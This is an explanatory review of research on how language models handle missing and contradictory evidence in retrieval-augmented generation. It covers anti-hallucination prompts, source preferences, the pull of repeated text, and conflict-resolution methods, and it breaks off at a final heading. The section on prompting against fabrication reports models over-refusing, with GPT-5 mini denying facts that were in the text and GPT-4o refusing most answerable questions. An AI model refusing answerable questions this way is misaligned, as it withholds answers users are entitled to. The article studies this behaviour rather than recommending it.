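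Google now uses the sufficiency check to decide when to search again. Rashtchian and Juan (2026), in *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG*, describe a doctor who asks about a patient's medicines, diet and allergic reactions. The first search finds nothing on allergies, so the checker identifies what is missing and the system searches for "rashes". They report accuracy up to 34% higher than with standard retrieval. These are Google's figures for its own product. The system also plans and rewrites its searches, so the check may account for only part of the gain. The test compares responses with known answers, so it shows little about what the system does when the missing fact doesn't exist.

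### Telling a model not to make things up

The easiest remedy is an instruction, and it can help. Dilmegani cites a 2025 study in *Communications Medicine* in which each of 300 patient descriptions contained one planted false detail. Telling the models to use only validated information and acknowledge uncertainty reduced the hallucination rate from 65.9% to 44.2%.

Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026), in *Not All Needles Are Found*, measured the downside of such an instruction. They inserted invented facts into Balzac's *La Comédie humaine*, which they had condensed to various lengths, and gave four models 30-question quizzes. Some questions asked for a stated fact, some required an inference, and some were traps. The standard prompt asked for the most logical answer the text supported. The strict prompt also told the model to reply "Not mentioned in the text or story" when the information was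 absent, and ended with "Don't make it up."

In the main test, the facts sat together in one paragraph, and the researchers varied its position and the length of the text. Average scores with the standard prompt and then the strict one were:

| Model | Stated facts | Inferences | Traps passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98.4% → 98.0% | 98.5% → 98.9% | 86.5% → 87.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 96.4% → 90.3% | 95.8% → 92.1% | 74.1% → 89.8% |
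| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.7% → 78.8% | 58.5% → 58.0% | 83.2% → 82.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 99.4% → 98.7% | 93.6% → 94.0% | 86.7% → 91.2% |

GPT-5 mini invented much less with the strict prompt, but it also denied facts that were in the text. Its accuracy fell most at its full length of 272,000 tokens, from 89% to 72% on stated facts and from 88% to 68% on inferences. DeepSeek improved on the traps with almost no loss of accuracy, and Gemini and Claude barely changed. In this test, only one of the four models lost much accuracy, despite the warning in the paper's abstract that these prompts reduce it sharply.

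The strict prompt added both a warning and permission to answer "not mentioned", neither of which was in the standard prompt. The permission may account for some of the improvement on traps. A third prompt that offered "not mentioned" without the warning would have separated the two effects.

Ebrahimzadeh and Salili then filled each model's context to its limit and scattered ten facts through the text in nine different patterns. Averaging their published scores over the nine patterns gives:

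| Model | Stated facts | Traps passed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81% → 81% | 94% → 99% |
| GPT-5 mini | 72% → 49% | 70% → 91% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 34% → 31% | 83% → 93% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 98% → 89% | 96% → 99% |

Even with the standard prompt, the models did worse when the facts were scattered. When the facts were in one paragraph, in documents of the same lengths, Gemini had found 99% of them and Claude 68%. With the facts scattered, the strict prompt reduced inventions in all four models, but it had a drawback for DeepSeek too.

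GPT-5 mini's average doesn't show its total failures in two of the nine patterns, where the strict prompt lowered its score on stated facts from 60% to zero while it passed every trap. A model that replied "not mentioned" to everything would get the same scores, which is why Ebrahimzadeh and Salili warn against reading a trap score by itself. They attribute the failures to the scattering of the facts and report a highly significant statistical test. But GPT-5 mini found all ten facts when they were spread evenly and the prompt was standard, so scattering can't be the whole explanation. The test also treats ten answers from one quiz as independent, although a single blanket refusal could have produced all ten failures. With only one quiz per combination of pattern and prompt, the results don't show how often such failures would occur.

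Muhamed and colleagues also found excessive refusal. They edited questions and passages so that some became unanswerable and others contained only a slight uncertainty that a competent reader could resolve. Given single passages, GPT-4o missed only 4.3% of the refusals it should have made, but it refused more than 60% of the questions it should have answered. With several documents, the best of more than 30 models refused correctly only 47.4% of the time. The scoring was strict, because a refusal counted only if the model also identified the right reason, such as missing information or a contradiction. But the reason helps the person asking decide what to do next, such as looking for a missing Porto budget or finding out which of two conflicting headcounts to trust.

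## How models choose between sources that disagree

When documents disagree, a model can pick one answer, report both or abstain. The Tarnbrook figures of 412 and 640 employees are a source conflict. If a model had learned the figure 365 in training and then received only the current filing, it would face a memory conflict. In that case, a user who asked for an answer from the documents would want the filing's figure. There is no such simple rule for a source conflict, because either figure would be grounded in a document.

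In the talk *Conflict Blindness*, Kurfalı (2026) uses the title term for answers that draw on one side of a conflict between sources without revealing the other. This can happen even when the sources come from a well-kept collection. The talk cites an estimate that about 3.3% of the facts in English Wikipedia contradict something else in it.

### Documents against memory

Early experiments concentrated on memory conflicts. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, created them by swapping names. One passage stated that the United States declared war on Germany in 1917. They changed "Germany" to "Taiwan" and asked whom the US fought in the First World War. Using only questions that the model had answered correctly from the original passage, they calculated

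memorization ratio = original answers / (original answers + swapped answers).

If a model gives the original answer 30 times, the swapped answer 60 times and something else 10 times, its ratio is 30/90, or 33%.

The main models were versions of T5, an early language model, trained to answer questions from passages. On questions from the training data, the ratio rose from under 15% for the smallest version to at least 50% for the largest. Training on passages that often lacked the answer also raised it, presumably because the model learned to rely less on passages. Adding swapped passages to the training data cut the ratio on the training questions from 29.5% to 2.6%. On unaltered questions, accuracy rose from 21.4% to 25.8% for a different data set but fell from 70.9% to 64.9% for the training questions.

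Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that swapping names made the passages too easy to dismiss. A text that calls London the capital of the USA and then mentions the Washington Monument doesn't make much sense. They had ChatGPT write a complete, coherent passage for the opposing answer instead, and tested eight models with different mixtures of passages. These are the memorization ratios for two of them on PopQA:

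| Passages supporting the model's memory | Passages against it | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3.7% | 8.9% |
| 1 | 2 | 30.0% | 50.3% |
| 1 | 1 | 43.0% | 65.4% |
| 2 | 2 | 63.3% | 75.4% |
| 2 | 1 | 86.2% | 91.0% |

When every passage contradicted their remembered answer, ChatGPT and GPT-4 nearly always gave the passages' answer instead. When a passage supported the remembered answer, they kept it much more often, which Xie and colleagues call confirmation bias. The term fits GPT-4 better than ChatGPT, which slightly favoured the opposing passage when given one of each. Relying on memory can be reasonable, since a well-remembered fact is effectively another source. But GPT-4 had answered only 50.8% of the PopQA questions correctly without documents, so its memory was a poor tie-breaker here.

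The order of the passages strongly affected some of these models. With one passage on each side, Llama2-7B's ratio was 33.3% when the passage supporting its memory came first and 82.8% when it came second. GPT-4's ratio changed by less than two points.

These models are long out of date, but Luo and colleagues found that a fluent document can still override a frontier model's memory. The greater risk now seems to be that models rely on documents too readily, rather than that they ignore them, as Longpre and colleagues worried.

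### Which sources models favour

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) used only fictional facts in *Whose Facts Win?* to study source conflicts without interference from the models' memory. They produced 7,440 pairs of tables about 373 invented people, organizations, buildings and other entities. The tables in each pair differ in one detail. For example, Sarah Kim's date of birth is 15 October 1986 in one table and 14 August 1987 in the other, and the model has to choose between them by answering A or B. The study tested thirteen open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters.

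The sources were fictional too, such as the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights and a social media user called @GrantedMortal7505. A model may favour a table for reasons unrelated to its source, such as its position. Schuster and colleagues therefore measured how much an answer's probability changed when they named the sources:

source preference = P(A with sources) − P(A without sources)

Here P(A) is the probability the model gives to "A", divided by the sum of its probabilities for "A" and "B".

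Suppose table A gives Tarnbrook 412 employees and table B gives 640. When neither table has a named source, the model assigns a probability of 0.54 to "A", 0.36 to "B" and the rest to other tokens, so P(A) is 0.54/0.90, or 60%. The researchers then attribute table A to a government registry and table B to a social media user. The probabilities become 0.63 and 0.27, and P(A) rises to 70%, so the preference for the registry is 10 percentage points.

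They also swap the order of the tables. If naming the sources raises the probability of 412 from 40% to 52% when its table comes second, the preference in that order is 12 points, and the average across both orders is 11. The model already favoured 412 in the first order, so naming the sources didn't change its choice there. A source preference measures how strongly a source influences the model, not how often the model chooses that source's answer.

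All thirteen models favoured a table with a named source over one marked "No source available". The combined ranking put governments first, newspapers second, and people and social media users last. Eleven models ranked both governments and newspapers above the other two groups. Models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers, while academic titles, age and gender had only weak effects.

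Within the same ranking of sources, the strength of a model's preferences can vary widely. Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, favoured governments over unnamed sources by 29.6 points but over social media users by only 3.4.

Asking a model which source it trusts is an imperfect way to predict which one it will favour. Schuster and colleagues compared stated and actual preferences in 195 combinations of a model and a pair of sources. In 139 of them, the stated preference favoured the same source as the actual preference but was significantly stronger. In 38, the stated preference significantly favoured the other source.

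In a separate test, the models could also choose "Can't be answered". That is clearly the best choice when two equally plausible tables have no sources, yet seven of the thirteen models gave it an average probability below 5%. Naming the sources made little difference to those seven. Only Qwen2.5-32B without sources and Qwen2.5-14B with them gave it more than 50% on average. The results without sources are the stronger evidence that these models abstain too rarely, because a model may have a good reason to pick the registry over an anonymous account.

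### Repetition can outweigh the source

Schuster and colleagues then gave the weaker source an advantage in numbers. A government source supported one answer and social media supported the other, in three arrangements:

| Support for the social media answer | Average change in preference | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical tables from different users | 33.9 points | All models favoured social media |
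| One table that names both users | 6.2 points | Models still favoured the government |
| The same user's table, shown twice | 30.0 points | All models favoured social media |

The second and third rows separate the effect of more supporters from the effect of more copies. Attributing one table to two users had little effect, while showing one user's table twice had almost as much effect as showing two tables from different users. The models were mostly responding to repeated text, which would be a serious weakness in a system that retrieves several copies of the same press release.

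Schuster and colleagues told models to assess each source's credibility and added that "simple repetition of information should not influence your choice". This weakened the effect of repetition, but in most cases not enough to restore the original ranking.

Fine-tuning, which means further training on a narrow task, worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained a copy of Gemma-3-4B, the student, to imitate the original model, the teacher. Each training example had a plain version with two tables and a version that repeated one of them. The training minimized

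loss = 0.2 × D(teacher on plain, student on plain) + 0.8 × D(teacher on plain, student on repeated).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ more. The first term preserves the student's ordinary preferences. The second pushes it to ignore the extra copy by answering the repeated version as the teacher answered the plain one.

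The training used newspapers and persons as sources, and the test used governments and social media users, with different entities. The fine-tuned model also received a prompt to consider credibility. Its results, in percentage points, were:

| Comparison | Effect of repetition | Preference for government without repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Government against no source | 45.9 → 9.55 | 29.6 → 21.5 |
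| Government against social media | 33.2 → 7.2 | 3.4 → 9.1 |

In the first comparison, the repetition effect fell by 79.2% while 72.5% of the original preference remained. In the second, the repetition effect fell by 78.3%, but the preference for governments almost tripled. The added prompt may account for some of both changes. The method also worked on kinds of source that weren't in its training, which is encouraging, but the test covered only one small model choosing between two letters.

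Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that deleting duplicate tables would also have solved the problem in this experiment. Real-world copies are harder to find because a rewritten press release shares few exact sentences with the original. The study doesn't show whether the fine-tuned model would resist rewritten copies.

### Conflicting facts in a longer text

Kurfalı and Östling (2025), in *Conflicting Needles in a Haystack*, tested what influences a model's choice between conflicting statements when none is correct. They inserted three incompatible statements into about 5,000 words of Wikipedia text. In one example, each statement named a different capital for the invented country Xaltruvia (Dralveth, Fyrundell or Zequarith). They varied how often each statement appeared, where it appeared and whether the surrounding text was on the same topic.

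They report the influence of each factor as an odds ratio. A ratio of 5.64 for repeating a statement five times means that repetition multiplies its odds against each rival by 5.64. If the three statements were otherwise equally attractive, the repeated one would win 5.64/(5.64 + 1 + 1), or 74% of the time, instead of a third. The ratios below are for statements placed together at the beginning of a text on an unrelated topic:

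| Model | Stated twice | Stated five times | Implied share of wins at five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.42 | 63.05 | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 10.48 | 8.00 | 80% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 3.33 | 7.66 | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.04 | 5.64 | 74% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3.63 | 2.34 | 54% |

Repetition helped in every model, and one extra copy often produced most of the effect. Llama-3.3-70B, the largest model, was among the least affected, but size doesn't explain the whole pattern.

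The paper's abstract also reports a recency bias, a preference for the statement that comes last, but the detailed results don't show this preference in general. When the statements stood together at the beginning of the text, Llama-3.1-8B's odds of choosing the third were 0.12 times its odds of choosing the first. When they were spread out near the end, the odds were about 14 times as high for the third as for the first. Other models responded differently, so a developer can't assume that a model will favor the last document.

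Even the invented names affected the model's choices, although no reader would consider a name a reason to believe one source over another. In the geography questions, Llama-3.1-8B's odds of choosing Zequarith were 0.08 times its odds of choosing Dralveth.

When eight open-weight models and two small commercial ones wrote their answers freely, an average of 82.6% of the answers named one option, 14.2% named more than one and 3.1% declined or expressed doubt. In a trial with 50 documents, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 consistently noticed the contradiction and usually refused to choose. Kurfalı and Östling didn't test those two further, partly to save money. The low rate of doubt therefore applies to smaller models, and the short trial suggests that larger ones could already do better.

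A follow-up appears to contradict this, but its results depended heavily on the prompt. In *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs*, Östling and Kurfalı (2026) put two conflicting names into collections of news articles and tested twelve models, including GPT-5.2. With about 1,000 words of text and a prompt ending in "Answer with only the full name", GPT-5.2 mentioned both names in only 2 of 3,000 responses. When the researchers removed that sentence, the number rose to 1,113. For GPT-5 nano, it rose from 1 to 367.

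Much of GPT-5.2's failure to report conflicts therefore came from following an instruction about format. Developers often add such instructions to make answers easy for software to read, and they may not realize that this prevents the model from reporting a conflict. Even without the instruction, GPT-5.2 gave a single name 63% of the time. Östling and Kurfalı set the models to use as little reasoning as possible and caution that the results may not hold at higher settings.

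It is still unclear why the other name disappears. Kurfalı lists three possibilities: the model never detects the conflict, it detects the conflict early but loses that information, or it detects the conflict but something like repetition then overrides it. GPT-5.2's change of behaviour suggests that it can at least sometimes detect a conflict without reporting it.

The language of a source also influenced the choice. Östling and Kurfalı ran each test twice, swapping which name appeared in which language, and counted a win for a language when the model chose the name in that language both times. Across the twelve models there was a strong bias against Russian, although the models could generally find Russian answers when there were no competing answers. Many models also favoured sources in the language of the question.

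The paper concludes that language was decisive in at most about 10% of cases, but it wrongly divides the count for each pair of languages by 1,200, the number of comparisons for all ten pairs together, instead of 120, the number for each pair. With texts of about 25,000 words, GPT-5 mini favoured English over Russian in 93 of the 120 comparisons and Russian over English in 4. Across all pairs, language decided 54% of GPT-5.2's comparisons. Someone who asks a question in English about a dispute covered in several languages may get mostly the English-language version.

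### Which web pages persuade models

In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) collected real web pages that disagree on questions such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They gave a model one paragraph supporting "yes" and one supporting "no", in both orders, and recorded its answer each time. A paragraph's win rate is the share of these trials in which the model gave the answer that paragraph supported.

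Every model except GPT-4 chose a paragraph's answer more often when the paragraph's meaning was closer to the question. When the researchers edited a paragraph to add scientific references or make its tone more neutral, models chose its answer about as often as before or less often. They chose it substantially more often when the researchers added a first line that began "The following text is about the question" and then repeated the question, although that line is no evidence for either answer.

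This suggests that a page can have more influence on a model if it resembles the question, much as a hard distractor draws more attention for the same reason. But the models are from 2023 or earlier, and the researchers didn't show them the pages' addresses or publication dates, so the experiment can't show whether models would ignore a respected publisher. Schuster and colleagues' results suggest that they wouldn't, at least when the source is clearly labelled. The models' indifference to added references isn't necessarily a fault, because a language model made the edits and a reference doesn't prove that the cited study exists or supports the claim.

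Some of the sources also disagreed less than they seemed to. One page placed coral snakes in Africa and another placed them in the southern United States, but the pages were about different groups of snakes. Choosing either page because it was more persuasive would be the wrong approach to that question.

### When these habits are reasonable

Counting sources is sensible when they are independent. Suppose there are only two candidate answers, equally likely at the start, and each source is right with probability r. A source then multiplies the odds of its answer by r/(1 − r). A press article that is right 70% of the time contributes 0.7/0.3, or 2.33, and an annual report that is right 95% of the time contributes 0.95/0.05, or 19. For Tarnbrook's headcount, that gives:

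| Support for 640 | Support for 412 | Probability that 640 is right |
|---|---|---|
| Two independent articles | One article | 70% |
| One article and a copy of it | One article | 50% |
| Two independent articles | Annual report | 22% |
| One article and a copy of it | Annual report | 11% |

A copied article adds no new evidence, so a model that counts it as a second source is too confident in the first article's claim. Even two independent articles shouldn't outweigh the annual report at these rates. But the calculation understates how strong the evidence from agreement can be when many answers are possible. Two reporters making separate mistakes are unlikely to both arrive at 640, so a match suggests that either the figure is right or they share a source. Telling which requires tracing where the articles got the figure.

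Favouring recent information makes sense for facts that change. The filing for 2025 is a better guide to Tarnbrook's current headcount than the one for 2023. But the date a figure describes matters more here than the date of publication. The press article came out a month after the annual report, so a model that trusted the newest document would choose 640. In the needle experiments, "recency" means a document's position in the context, which is unrelated to either date.

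Preferring official sources is also a reasonable default, and would favour a company registry over an anonymous account, but a source's authority depends on the subject. Schuster and colleagues cite a 1951 study in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, although their models would generally rank a newspaper above an individual. Tarnbrook's annual report deserves more trust than a newspaper on how many people the company employs, but probably not on whether its scales are better than a competitor's.

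## Methods for reconciling contradictory documents

A good answer to a disagreement depends on why the documents disagree. The problem is common: Liu and colleagues, who built ConflictScore, cite an estimate that searches return contradictory evidence for 25% of questions, even unambiguous ones. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, a study from Google, divide search results into five types and define the right response to each:

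| Type | Right response | Tarnbrook example |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | Answer directly, without hedging | The Porto plant will open in 2027. |
| Complementary information (the answers differ but can all be true) | Combine the answers, without presenting a debate | Someone asks what "Tarnbrook's new plant" costs. The Tarnbrook Foods plant cost €30 million, and the documents give no cost for the Tarnbrook Instruments plant. |
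| Conflicting opinions or research findings | Summarize each side neutrally | None of the five documents; two reviewers who disagree about the company's scales would qualify. |
| Outdated information | Give the newest answer, with older ones optional | 412 employees, not 365 |
| Misinformation | Disregard the wrong source | 412 employees, not 640 |

The headcount question belongs to two types, because the 2023 filing is outdated and the press article is wrong, but the taxonomy allows only one type per question. A model that chose "outdated information" might then answer 640, the most recently published figure.

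The rule for misinformation is also debatable. Mentioning the figure of 640, as the good reply shown earlier does, is safer than omitting it, because the model may be mistaken about which source is wrong, and a user who has seen the article will wonder about the figure.

### The CONFLICTS benchmark

To test models on these types, Cattan and colleagues built CONFLICTS, a set of 458 questions with an average of 9.2 Google results each. Two annotators labelled every question independently and discussed their differences, and a third reviewed the result. They labelled 161 questions as having no conflict, 115 as having complementary answers, 115 as having conflicting opinions, 62 as having outdated information and 5 as having misinformation. The questions came from data sets known to provoke disagreement, so these counts don't show how often each type occurs in ordinary searches. Five misinformation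 examples are also too few to show much about how models handle false sources.

A model judge checked whether each response followed the right behaviour for its type, and it agreed with people on 89 of 100 examples. Averaged over six model set-ups, the results were:

| Prompt | Right behaviour |
|---|---|
| Plain | 64.5% |
| Name the type and answer in one step | 71.2% |
| Name the type first, then answer in a second step | 73.5% |
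| True type supplied | 88.7% |

Supplying the true type improved how models presented their answers but not how often they found the right one. On questions with a single correct answer, about 89% of responses included it with or without the type. The judge's criteria also depend on the type, so supplying it gives the model information about which style will score well.

The breakdown for Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning shows where the improvement came from:

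| Type | Plain | Type named first | True type supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 78.4% | 74.7% | 90.1% |
| Complementary information | 83.3% | 83.3% | 94.7% |
| Outdated information or misinformation | 74.2% | 75.8% | 80.3% |
| Conflicting opinions | 36.2% | 73.3% | 87.9% |

Naming the type of conflict first helped greatly with contested topics, where models otherwise tended to present one side. It hardly helped with outdated or false sources, where the gain was about one question. Even giving models the correct type added only six points there, presumably because a model can know that some source is wrong without knowing which one.

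Identifying the type of conflict is still difficult. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) repeated the classification test in October 2026 on 406 of the questions. Gemini 3.8 Flash chose the right type for 70.0%, compared with 61.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. More reasoning lowered the newer model's score to 66.7%. Every system did badly on misinformation, but that result means little because there were only four examples.

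They also tested eleven classifiers, which return a probability for each type without writing text. These scored between 50.0% and 67.0% and cost at most $0.41 per thousand questions, compared with $3.65 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A developer could run a classifier on every question and send only the quarter it is least certain about to Gemini 3.8 Flash. For eight of the eleven classifiers, this combination did not score significantly differently from Gemini 3.8 Flash alone and cost 25–37% as much.

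### MADAM-RAG

A prompt that contains all the documents lets frequent answers crowd out rare ones. MADAM-RAG, from Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, avoids this by giving each document to a separate copy of the model, called an agent. It takes a question and a set of documents and proceeds as follows:

1. Each agent answers from its own document and explains its answer.
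2. Another copy of the model, the aggregator, reads the agents' answers but not the documents. It lists every answer it considers correct, with an explanation, or replies "unknown" if there is none.
3. Each agent reads the aggregator's reply and keeps or changes its own answer.
4. The aggregator and agents repeat this until no agent changes its answer, for at most three rounds.

For Tarnbrook's headcount, three agents would report 412, 365 and 640, and the other two would find no answer. The aggregator could then reject 640 only if the agents had mentioned that their figures came from an annual report and a press article. The prompts don't ask for this, so anyone using the method should add a request for each document's publisher and date. With five documents, each round takes six model calls, so an answer that takes three rounds needs 18 calls instead of one.

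Wang, Prasad and colleagues also created RAMDocs, a test that combines several causes of disagreement. It has 500 ambiguous questions, such as what year Michael Jordan was born (1963 for the basketball player, 1956 for the computer scientist). Each question has one to three valid answers, each supported by one to three documents. Up to two more documents contain a false answer, and up to two are irrelevant. A response passes only if it includes every valid answer and no false one.

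The scores with a plain prompt and then with MADAM-RAG were:

| Model | FaithEval (one right answer) | AmbigDocs (several valid answers) | RAMDocs (mixed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 27.3% → 43.1% | 54.2% → 58.2% | 32.6% → 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38.5% → 57.7% | 41.2% → 52.7% | 20.6% → 26.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 21.0% → 38.5% | 51.5% → 63.0% | 25.0% → 28.0% |

The method helped most when documents disagreed for only one reason. But on RAMDocs it gained only 2 to 6 points, which is small for so many extra calls, and at least about two-thirds of the responses still failed. The debate contributed less than the separate reading. With Llama-3.3-70B, a single round scored 37.8% on FaithEval, so two-thirds of the improvement came before any agent had revised its answer. One round may be enough for most purposes, though nobody has shown that current frontier models need even one.

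### ConflictRAG

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictRAG*, compare the documents with each other directly. Their system retrieves five documents, which form ten pairs, and then works in four steps:

1. A small classifier compares the embeddings of each pair and predicts whether the documents conflict. It also labels the conflict as factual, temporal or a matter of opinion.
2. If the classifier's confidence is below 0.7, a language model judges the pair instead.
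3. The system resolves each conflict by type. It prefers the latest source in a temporal conflict, keeps all views in a conflict of opinion, and ranks the sources in a factual conflict.
4. A language model writes the answer, with notes on the conflict, the source and how confident the answer is.

To rank sources, a language model scores every document from 0 to 1 on authority, recency, relevance, specificity and consistency with the other documents. The system then gives each criterion a weight. For m documents, let p(i, j) be document i's share of the total score on criterion j. Then

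E(j) = −(1/ln m) × the sum over documents of p(i, j) ln p(i, j),

weight(j) = (1 − E(j)) / the sum over criteria of (1 − E).

If all documents score the same on a criterion, E is 1 and the criterion's weight is zero. The weight increases as the documents' scores differ more. The highest-ranked document is the one closest to the best scores in the set and furthest from the worst.

Across 200 factual conflicts, this procedure picked the source that people preferred 82.7% of the time, compared with 78.3% when a language model chose directly. On ConflictQA, a set of questions with contradictory evidence, the whole system answered 68.9% of questions correctly, versus 49.2% for ordinary retrieval.

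Most of that improvement doesn't require the full system. GPT-4o mini scored 63.1% with a single prompt to identify, classify and resolve the conflicts. Some of the remaining gap came from the judge's bias toward annotated answers. After correcting for this, Wang, Li and colleagues found that the system scored 3.1 to 3.7 points higher than the single prompt across three data sets. A developer should probably try the single prompt first.

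The small classifier alone detected contradictions with 89.2% accuracy and no model fees. Having a language model check only the pairs the classifier was uncertain about raised accuracy to just 90.8% and cost $0.026 per question. Having the language model check every pair reached 95.1% and cost $0.068 per question, which may be worth the extra four cents when a missed contradiction could do real harm.

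### Methods that compare documents with the model's memory

Three other methods mainly address memory conflicts. They are less useful for source conflicts because none of them directly checks one document against another.

*Seeing through the Conflict* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes transparent conflict resolution (TCR), which calculates three numbers before the model answers. The numbers measure how closely the question and the context match in topic, how well they agree factually, and how likely the model is to know the answer already. Small networks convert the numbers into vectors and add them to the start of the input to steer the answer. The method is called transparent because a developer can inspect the numbers, though the user still gets an ordinary answer.

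TCR adds 0.3% to the model's parameters and slows it by about 6%. With one Google result per question, it raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy on Natural Questions to 54.8%, compared with 51.2% for the best alternative tested. Its effect on misleading documents is unclear because the paper's text and table conflict. According to the text, such documents overrode the model's correct memory 29.3 points less often with TCR. In the table, the rate rises from 19.5% to 61.9% on one data set, in a column where lower is supposed to be better.

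*FaithfulRAG* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) first has the model write down what it remembers about the question and extract individual facts. The system uses these facts to find the most similar parts of the documents, and the model drafts an answer from those parts. The model then checks whether the draft is reliable and complete, adds material from the full documents if necessary, and answers again. This takes at least four model calls. The method raised Llama-3.1-8B's average accuracy across four tests from 67.0% to 81.9%.

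In much of the data for these tests, researchers altered passages to contradict what models learned in training, then counted the altered answer as correct. A higher score therefore mostly shows that a model follows its documents more closely, whether or not they are right.

Liu, Shang and Zhang (2025), in *TruthfulRAG*, used the same four tests. Their system works with facts in a structured form:

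1. A model converts the documents into triples, such as (Tarnbrook Instruments, employees at end of 2025, 412), and links them in a graph.
2. The system finds up to ten chains of linked facts that match the question.
3. It measures the model's uncertainty about the answer without any documents, then again with each chain.
4. It keeps the chains that raise the uncertainty by more than a set threshold, and the model answers from those.

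The measure of uncertainty is entropy, which is low when the model strongly favours one continuation and high when it considers several plausible. For a chain p, the test is

ΔH = H(answer with p) − H(answer without documents) > τ,

where τ is the threshold, usually 1. The idea is that a chain which makes the model less certain probably contradicts its memory and may be correcting it.

That assumption fails when the model's memory is right. Suppose a model correctly remembers 412 employees, with an entropy of 1.2. If a chain containing 412 lowered the entropy to 0.4, the system would discard it. If a chain containing the false figure 640 raised the entropy to 2.5, the system would keep it.

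With GPT-4o mini, TruthfulRAG averaged 78.8%, compared with 76.5% for FaithfulRAG and 68.6% for ordinary retrieval. Its lead over FaithfulRAG was under one point with the other two models tested. Removing the uncertainty filter lowered GPT-4o mini's average by about 1.4 points, so most of the benefit didn't depend on this questionable step.

### When most of the documents are wrong

Suppose a second newspaper copies the April article about Tarnbrook, so that two documents give 640 employees and only the annual report gives 412. Models tend to favour repeated claims, and a method for resolving conflicts should correct this bias.

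The MADAM-RAG paper tests this case most directly. Wang, Prasad and colleagues took 200 questions with two valid answers, each supported by one document, and added one to three documents that supported the same false answer. Plain prompting's performance fell by 46%. MADAM-RAG's performance also fell, but it stayed higher however many false documents they added. Giving the annual report its own agent ensures that the figure 412 reaches the aggregator, but the aggregator still receives two replies of 640 and may count them as independent.

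ConflictRAG could make the problem worse. Imagine that the documents get these scores, and that they tie on the other three criteria:

| Document | Authority | Consistency with the others |
|---|---|---|
| Annual report (412) | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Press article (640) | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Copy of the article (640) | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The documents differ most on consistency, so the formula gives it 87% of the weight and authority only 13%. Both articles then outrank the annual report. Wang, Li and colleagues acknowledge that consistency can favour a wrong majority, but they note that removing it lowered the accuracy of source selection by only 2.1%. This suggests that the majority was usually right in their data, but it doesn't show what happens when the majority is wrong. Removing the criterion to avoid this failure seems worth the small loss in accuracy.

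Some systems deliberately favor the majority position. *To Isolate or to Score?* (2026) includes a prompt to identify the position most documents support, and a scoring guide that gives the lowest score, zero, to a document that completely contradicts all the others. Under that guide, a correct annual report could score zero because two other documents repeat the same mistake.

The three memory-based methods offer little protection here. A model might remember enough about a famous person to contradict a false claim, but no model is likely to remember the headcount of a small private company. TCR would then rely on the documents, and neither FaithfulRAG nor TruthfulRAG has a step to detect that one article copied the other. Any of these systems would benefit from counting copies only once.

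### When nothing settles the matter

Now suppose there are only two documents, with no titles, dates or publishers, and they give 412 and 640 for the same day. The right response is to report both figures and state that the documents don't settle the question. The methods differ in how close their normal output comes to this:

| Method | Reports the disagreement? | When nothing settles it |
|---|---|---|
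| Naming the type first | Yes, for opinions | The two types for outdated and false sources assume that one answer is better |
| MADAM-RAG | Sometimes, in its explanation | May list both figures, choose one or reply "unknown" |
| ConflictRAG | Yes, in a note | Still ranks one source first, unless the scores tie |
| TCR | No | Gives one answer |
| FaithfulRAG | No | Gives one answer |
| TruthfulRAG | No | Gives one answer |

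ConflictRAG's note is an advantage because the user at least learns of the other figure. The system would be better if it also declined to choose when two sources had nearly equal scores. MADAM-RAG's "unknown" avoids a false choice but leaves out that the answer is probably one of two numbers, which a user would rather know.

Prompts alone may not make smaller models abstain reliably. In *From Evidence to Judgment*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on 736 questions, of which 128 had documents that couldn't support an answer. Even with 1,965 words of instructions, none had an F1 score above 0.429 for refusing correctly. After being trained to judge each document, name the type of conflict, and then answer or refuse, all four scored at least 0.826. However, those 128 questions test whether a model notices missing evidence, not whether it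 notices that two good answers contradict each other.

*MoM* (2026), a study of memory systems for AI agents, tested a situation closer to the Tarnbrook case. In each of 140 trials, two reports gave different locations for the same object, with nothing to indicate which was newer or more reliable. Eight distracting items followed, and then a check established the correct location. The MoM system stored both locations and flagged the conflict every time it was asked before the check. After the check, it gave the correct location 97.9% of the time.

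A system that kept only the latest report gave one confident answer, which was right only by chance. Keeping the raw reports worked better at first. The model noticed the conflict in 96.4% of cases, but it answered correctly only 57.1% of the time after the check. The reports were much simpler than real documents, so the near-perfect scores may not carry over. The approach suits research that continues over several searches, because an early guess can't replace a figure that later turns out to be right. For Tarnbrook, the interim answer would be, "The documents give 412 and 640 employees for the same date, and nothing in them shows which is right. The company's annual report should settle it."

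## How longer reasoning changes the error rate

Reasoning gives a model a chance to check a date or notice a wrong company name before it answers, but it also produces more text in which the model can make something up. Which effect is larger depends on the task, and much of the best-known evidence doesn't separate the effect of reasoning from the effects of other differences between models.

### DeepSeek R1 and V3

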